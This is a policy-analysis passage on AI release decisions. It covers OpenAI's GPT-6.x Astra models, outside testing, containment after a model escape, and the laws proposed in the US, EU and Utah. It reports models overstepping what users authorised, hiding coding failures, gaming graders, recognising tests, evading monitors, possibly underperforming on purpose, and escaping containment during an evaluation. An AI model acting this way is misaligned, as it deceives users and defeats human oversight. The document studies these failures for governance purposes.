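| Compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
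|---|---|---|
| Staying within what the user authorised | Worse | Similar on most alignment tests |
| Reporting accurately on its own work | Worse | More likely to omit known obstacles |
| OpenAI's decision | Not released | Released |

GPT-6.2 Astra was thus worse than GPT-6 Astra at an ability very similar to one of the two on which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. If OpenAI had a strict rule against any decline in honest reporting, GPT-6.2 can't have met it.

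The size of the decline is hard to judge. Owen relays a report in The New Stack, a technology publication, that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. This figure may come from the system card's "Blocker Deception" test. Owen points out that a rare event is still rare after its rate doubles. For a programmer who gives the model 50 tasks a week, misleading reports would rise from one a fortnight to one a week if the model used to hide a problem in 1% of tasks, and from 10 a week to 20 if the old rate was 20%.

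OpenAI may have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra but not GPT-6.2 because Astra's decline was much larger, or because the overstepping mattered more to the company than the inaccurate reports. It may also have judged that monitoring made up for the remaining problem. Any of these would be a reasonable basis for a decision. But the summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with Astra, so readers can't tell which explanation is right or how close GPT-6.2 came to being held back too.

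A standard based on the previous model can also become weaker. If OpenAI compares its next model with GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that hides coding failures at twice the old rate will count as no worse than its predecessor. Mowshowitz worries instead that a model may behave worse in real use even if its test score is unchanged, because models are getting better at recognising tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

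Reactions to the release give this worry some support. Ten days after the release, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that "mission creep" was common, that the model seemed good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would reward, and that most feedback was negative. These are impressions from one critic and some early users, so they can't establish how often the model exceeds its instructions.

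GPT-6.1 Astra had checked back too little, but one early reviewer, Theo Browne, had nearly the opposite complaint about the model he reviewed. Owen reports that two hours into building a video game level, the model stopped to ask which of two obscurely named files a part of its own system should write to. A model that asks questions its user can't answer is safer than one that guesses, but it isn't much more useful, and users who get many such questions may start approving everything.

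### A flaw that outside testers found before the launch

The evidence on biological weapons is easier to follow because SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates. OpenAI had already rated the model High for biological and chemical risks. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later.

SecureBio had tested several versions that used the same underlying model with different safeguards. In one early version, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. That version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, presumably the checks that suppliers of synthetic DNA run on orders. A comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had refused much more readily. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November. The updated version without classifiers refused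 every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

The versions with full safeguards had always refused these requests, so the public would probably have been protected from this weakness anyway. The repair still mattered because the model would otherwise have offered little resistance to a jailbreak that got past the classifiers. It is also a rare documented case of a developer fixing a safeguard before release because an outsider found a fault. SecureBio couldn't have blocked the launch, and nothing in its account suggests that the repair delayed it.

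OpenAI itself also found that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak in some tests, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. Mowshowitz considers this change a partial remedy. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, so it had to meet the framework's requirements in one more category than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

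### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

OpenAI had already stopped training and evaluating its most capable models when it confirmed that it was withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. The pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The August pause had covered only some reinforcement learning. Stopping evaluations as well this time made sense, because the models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped during an evaluation. But a company that stops testing also stops collecting evidence about whether its models are safe. If GPT-6.1 Astra was among the paused models, OpenAI could not have tested a corrected version until October, and the pause might have delayed the launch even if the model had passed. Some of the 17 to 47 days could therefore be due to the pause rather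 than the bar.

The condition for restarting presumably concerned containment, since that was what had failed. By November, OpenAI was running frontier training without live internet access and using its strongest models to test the containment continually. It also had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Some of these controls may not have been in place on 1 October. OpenAI decided for itself when to restart, as it had in August.

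Cutting off the internet is the most convincing of these measures because it removes the route that the research model used. Using models to test the containment is less reliable, because a model that reports no holes may have missed one or found one and failed to report it. OpenAI had already concluded that it probably couldn't catch GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming, so a lack of reported holes from a model like that is weak evidence that the containment is sound.

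The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. According to Fortune, the August procedures allowed up to 30 minutes for an alert to go out, plus 30 minutes for staff to rule out a false alarm. If that timetable still applies, an hour could pass before the order, and the new system would shorten only the last step. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research have tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found ways for an agent to avoid it.

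### Safety cases and reviews before staff use

In the same November publication, OpenAI introduced safety cases. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

Unlike a set of test scores, a safety case has to connect the scores to a claim. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the claim might have been that the model rarely acts beyond what its user has authorised, and that monitors catch the exceptions. Suppose staff ran 500 tests and found no violations. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 unauthorised actions a day if customers gave the model a million tasks a day. Staff would then have to show that the monitors catch nearly all of these, or that the ones they miss do little harm. They would also have to argue that the tests resembled real use and that the model didn't behave better because it recognised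 them.

GPT-6.1 Astra's actual results would have weakened both steps of this argument. More unauthorised actions leave more for the monitors to catch, and inaccurate reports make those actions harder for users to notice. Unlike the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar", a well-written safety case would show which step had failed and what evidence would repair it.

The review before staff use may matter more than the one before release for a failing like this, because a model that exceeds its authority can do particular damage inside an AI company, where it may be able to reach the code and systems that train its successors. Jain made a similar point in September when she said development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". But OpenAI's confirmation that day concerned the release, so it doesn't settle whether staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra.

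OpenAI still certifies the safeguards itself at both stages. Safety cases give its reviewers something more definite to reject, and outsiders could check them if the company published them with the reviewers' objections.

### Scientists who welcomed the decision

The day after the announcement, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that it was "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release when safety tests fell short. But he wanted a way to determine how OpenAI had made the decision, and independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation.

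Barez also warned against training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared, because the cause might remain. He wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's similar scores on most alignment tests are therefore reassuring only if the model behaves the same way for customers as it does in the tests.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate over the decision peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports OpenAI's choice, but it also supports Barez's request, because brakes must meet published standards that the carmaker didn't write. Baronchelli acknowledged that the information released so far didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. He was more concerned about many agents working together, since their interactions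 can amplify a failure to respect boundaries, and tests of a single agent may not predict this.

Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as "one small step" but did not think slowing down was the point. He wanted governments, not AI companies, to lead on clear regulation and set enforceable boundaries for frontier AI development.

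## Laws and proposals that give the decision to someone outside the company

Governments have begun to give outsiders a role in decisions about advanced AI, though usually a small one. An outside body may be able to read a company's safety report, test its model, or block a release, but most of the laws and agreements now in force provide only for reports.

### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

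At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

This is a conditional halt in which the company writes the adequacy standard and certifies its own safeguards. The release goes ahead unless someone decides otherwise. Transparency was supposed to be the check on the company. Signatories promised to publish how they were implementing the commitments, to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in risk assessments, and to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

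Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. It did not publish a model card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. That card was short, and a fuller one followed on 28 April. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by AISI, the British government's testing body. But according to TIME, Google had given AISI the model only after the public release.

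Google has a reasonable case on the wording of the commitments, which set no deadline for publishing test results and didn't require a government to test a model first. The critics have the better case on the commitments' purpose. Anyone could misuse the model from 25 March, whatever Google called the release, so a safety report in April came too late to inform the decision. Nothing in the dispute showed that the model had crossed one of Google's risk thresholds, but outsiders couldn't check this when the model was released, and no body was responsible for ruling on the complaint.

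### State laws that hold a company to its own policy

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives promises like these some legal force. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from internal deployment.

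SB 53 sets no level of acceptable risk. If a company's framework says it will not release a model without certain safeguards and the company does so anyway, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. The company can change the rule as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Under SB 53, Anthropic could still have replaced its promise to pause, but it would have risked a penalty by breaking the promise while it was in the policy. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

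New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, came closer to an outside standard by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have made the first decision, but a court could have judged it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new state office will oversee it. Under both state laws, a developer can release a model without anyone outside the company agreeing that it is safe.

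The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from 2026. The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident, and the federal draft has no such limit. The state definition could therefore exclude 60 deaths from separate poisonings that a model helped cause, even though it would include 60 deaths from one attack.

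CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how states continued to pass AI laws while the Trump administration tried to reduce regulation and remove obstacles to AI development, including through a December 2025 order on a national policy framework.

### The White House Accord and early access to models

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the commitments include preventing models from gaining unintended access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person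 board to oversee AI safety.

The Accord is voluntary, and a company that fails an audit can still release its model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because an independent auditor can find things a company would rather not publish.

The White House has since added deadlines. The companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they have common standards to audit against. If the standards are specific, they could become the first adequacy standard that all six companies share.

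The federal government also tests some models before release. An executive order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of early access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days. Thirty days is enough to find some faults, since SecureBio took 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, report a weakness, and check OpenAI's repair.

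It is much less clear what happens if the government finds a fault it considers serious. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained in September that the framework for these reviews was confidential. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring federal approval for each advanced model would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, so the process may already be less voluntary than the order suggests. Developers also know that the government can resort to export controls, as it did in June with Anthropic's Fable 5. But without a published standard, developers can't know in advance what would satisfy the reviewers, and the public can't tell whether a model did.

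### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models of any government discussed here. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them.

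Most large developers rely on a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the Code, a developer must define tiers for each systemic risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It may continue with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must address them, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

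The Code therefore regulates how a company decides what risk is acceptable, but largely lets the company set the level. One developer might accept a filter that stops 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, while another accepts 90% because it also bans suspicious users quickly. Both could comply if they justified their choices well. Each would send a report to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release, so officials might start reading it on the day the public gets the model.

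After that, the Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and appoint independent experts. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So the developer certifies its own safeguards first and the Commission can overrule it, but the model stays on sale by default. The Commission doesn't appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model in the first four months of having these powers.

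### Bills in Congress

So far, a working gate before release exists only in American proposals. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that they took it from the oversight chapter of the 269-page Great American AI Act and went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks. Progress then slowed, and on 17 September Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

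Two stronger proposals followed: the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The representatives published an outline of their bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and then a discussion draft. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, except that the defaults for FRONTIER and SAFE are inferred from their descriptions.

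| Proposal | Adequacy standard | Who tests and who decides | Default | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | No binding federal standard | Independent organisations test; the government can block | Release proceeds | Not law; Obernolte not formally on the revised bill |
| MONITOR | Requirements for a licence | Independent organisations test; the government approves | Halt continues | Not law |
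| SAFE AI | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside companies test; the Commerce Secretary can block | Release proceeds | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The default matters most when the regulator is slow. If 20 models were waiting for review, MONITOR would keep them all off the market, while FRONTIER would presumably let them be sold. MONITOR thus resembles the approval of a new drug, and the other two are closer to a clinical hold.

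SAFE is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as directly addressing the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of research. It would also have evaluators test models before internal deployment. The case of GPT-6 Astra shows why that is useful, since OpenAI tightened its controls on the model weeks before any customer could use it. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the bill would not apply for 18 months, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months.

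### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers would need at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

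In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing the most advanced development. He would let the government block risky training as well as releases. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

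A fixed wait is easy to enforce, because anyone with access to the company's records can count the days. But by itself it sets no standard for adequate safeguards, so the company could continue on day 91 even if the tests had gone badly. It would have to be combined with the power to block. Amodei's outline is a set of principles, not a bill, so it doesn't yet specify what result would justify a block.

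OpenAI has called for shared safety checks at successive capability thresholds. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, proposed "industry-led standards" in September, as well as global standards, even if the global ones slowed capability growth. OpenAI also urged congressional offices to pass basic safety legislation. In early December, its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published another call for standards.

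Shared checks would prevent mismatches like the one in April, when OpenAI's policy had a threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic's did not. But companies that write standards together may choose ones they all already meet, and an industry group can't easily hold back a member that disagrees. OpenAI's call for standards doesn't replace a certifier, and as of early December it had no legal force.

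### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

In Utah, an outside body already controls how much an AI product may do, though the product is far less dangerous than a frontier model. Under an agreement with the state, an app from Nolla Health can diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels for it. The app chooses from treatments approved in advance and can't prescribe oral drugs.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

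1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

The state's own description differs. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The second stage has a weekly review, and the third has a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions. For a product to advance, physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions over hundreds of cases, and the AI must never miss a "hard stop", a rule that makes it turn away or refer certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

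Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in earlier cases. If the app's true agreement rate is 96%, it has about a 79% chance of getting at least 95 agreements in 100 cases, compared with about 6% for an app with a true rate of 90%. Even 100 cases would therefore keep out most poor products, but an app with a true rate of 93% would still pass 29% of the time. That is a good reason to ask for hundreds of cases, but the first 100 patients can supply that many only if many of them need more than one prescription.

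The hard stops are harder to test because few patients trigger them. If 10 of the first 100 patients should be turned away, an app that misses one such patient in ten has a 35% chance of catching all 10. The state could learn more by having testers pose as pregnant patients, and it says that outside auditors stress-test the guardrails.

The last stage relies on sampling. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them contain a serious error. An audit of a random 10% has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Over six months the chance rises to 96%, but by then about 30 patients will have received a bad prescription. This is tolerable for a face cream, since most of the harm would be irritated skin. For the same reason, the office is less willing to pilot a product if a wrong answer would do serious or irreversible harm.

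A physician and the AI can agree and both be wrong, particularly if the physician sees the AI's answer first. The reviewers also may not be independent. ASCO AI in Oncology identifies Zaid Fadul as both Nolla's chief medical adviser and a member of the physician team overseeing the pilot. State officials therefore need the outside auditors, who see the decision logs without patients' names.

Utah has specified its halt unusually well in most other respects. The company can propose benchmarks, but the Utah Office of AI Policy and the state's licensing division have to approve them. A product stays at its current stage until it meets its benchmark, however long that takes. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full human review. The office can also end a pilot at any time, for any reason. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial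 Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement.

An older pilot suggests that the state takes the stages seriously. Doctronic, an AI service that renews existing prescriptions, started in October 2025. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that it was still in its first phase in June 2026, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had written to object to the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state also made the rule for advancing stricter while Doctronic was trying to meet it, which companies seldom do with rules they write themselves. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to advance, but now needs 250 within each group of medications.

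Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked ASCO AI in Oncology whether the acne app is a medical device that needs FDA review. The state says that its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority, which leaves her question open.

Utah may also write a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language from 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards would not count, so the acne app would probably fall into the draft's most autonomous category from its second stage onward.

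### The argument over a drug-style regulator

Supporters of an FDA for AI want a certifier that has no stake in the product and whose refusal the company can't overrule. AI companies' policies lack both features. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also wanted independent audits to be mandatory, because companies decide how much access auditors get when access is voluntary.

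There is a strong case for having someone outside the company decide whether safeguards are adequate. Anthropic and OpenAI were both still changing their own standards shortly before applying them to a release, which a drug company can't do. Even an honest, careful executive will find it easier to accept a favourable reading of unclear results when the alternative is a delay.

The main practical objection is that there are no agreed tests for the worst risks, whereas the FDA can check whether patients on a drug lived longer than patients on a placebo. OpenAI's and AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's restraint suggested opposite conclusions, so a regulator would have had to decide which mattered more. It would have relied on judgement much as the company did, though without the company's financial interest.

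With tests this weak, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Putting it on the company, as drug law does, could keep nearly every model off the market, including ones that would help defenders repair software or doctors treat patients. Drug law developed alongside trials that good drugs could pass, and copying its burden of proof without such trials would come close to a moratorium. Some supporters would welcome a moratorium, but they should argue for it openly.

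Delay depends partly on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a proposed gate run by CAISI and concludes that it would constrain companies only as far as the agency's capacity allowed. Suppose five companies each release a major model every 75 days, about the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a review takes 60 days. The agency would need four review teams working continuously. Each model would then come out 60 days later, but companies could release models as often as before. With only two teams, the backlog would keep growing, and the agency would have to cut its reviews short or hold back models it had no particular reason to distrust.

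Private testers could add capacity, as intended under FRONTIER and MONITOR, and could update their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. But there are about five leading developers, so a tester that worked for all of them would lose a fifth of its customers if one left over a harsh report. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent at this scale. Private testing would be more credible if the regulator chose the tester for each model and the developer only paid for it.

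Opponents also fear that incumbents would capture the regulator. When Amodei published his outline, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Large companies can afford compliance staff and long reviews that might ruin a small competitor, and they employ many of the experts a regulator would want to hire. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds partly address this objection by exempting start-ups that fall below them, but they would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

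A separate danger is that politicians could block a model to punish a company they dislike. The US order against Fable 5 came without a detailed explanation. Anthropic's framework calls for safeguards against misuse of the blocking power. Governments would do well to publish their refusal letters, as the FDA does, without technical details that would help an attacker.

The drug analogy is weakest on timing, because an AI model, unlike an unapproved drug in a warehouse, can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release decision. A regulator that examined models only when they were ready for sale would have missed that incident. To prevent a similar one, it would need authority over training and internal deployment, as SAFE and Amodei's outline propose, and inspectors who could order a halt during that work.
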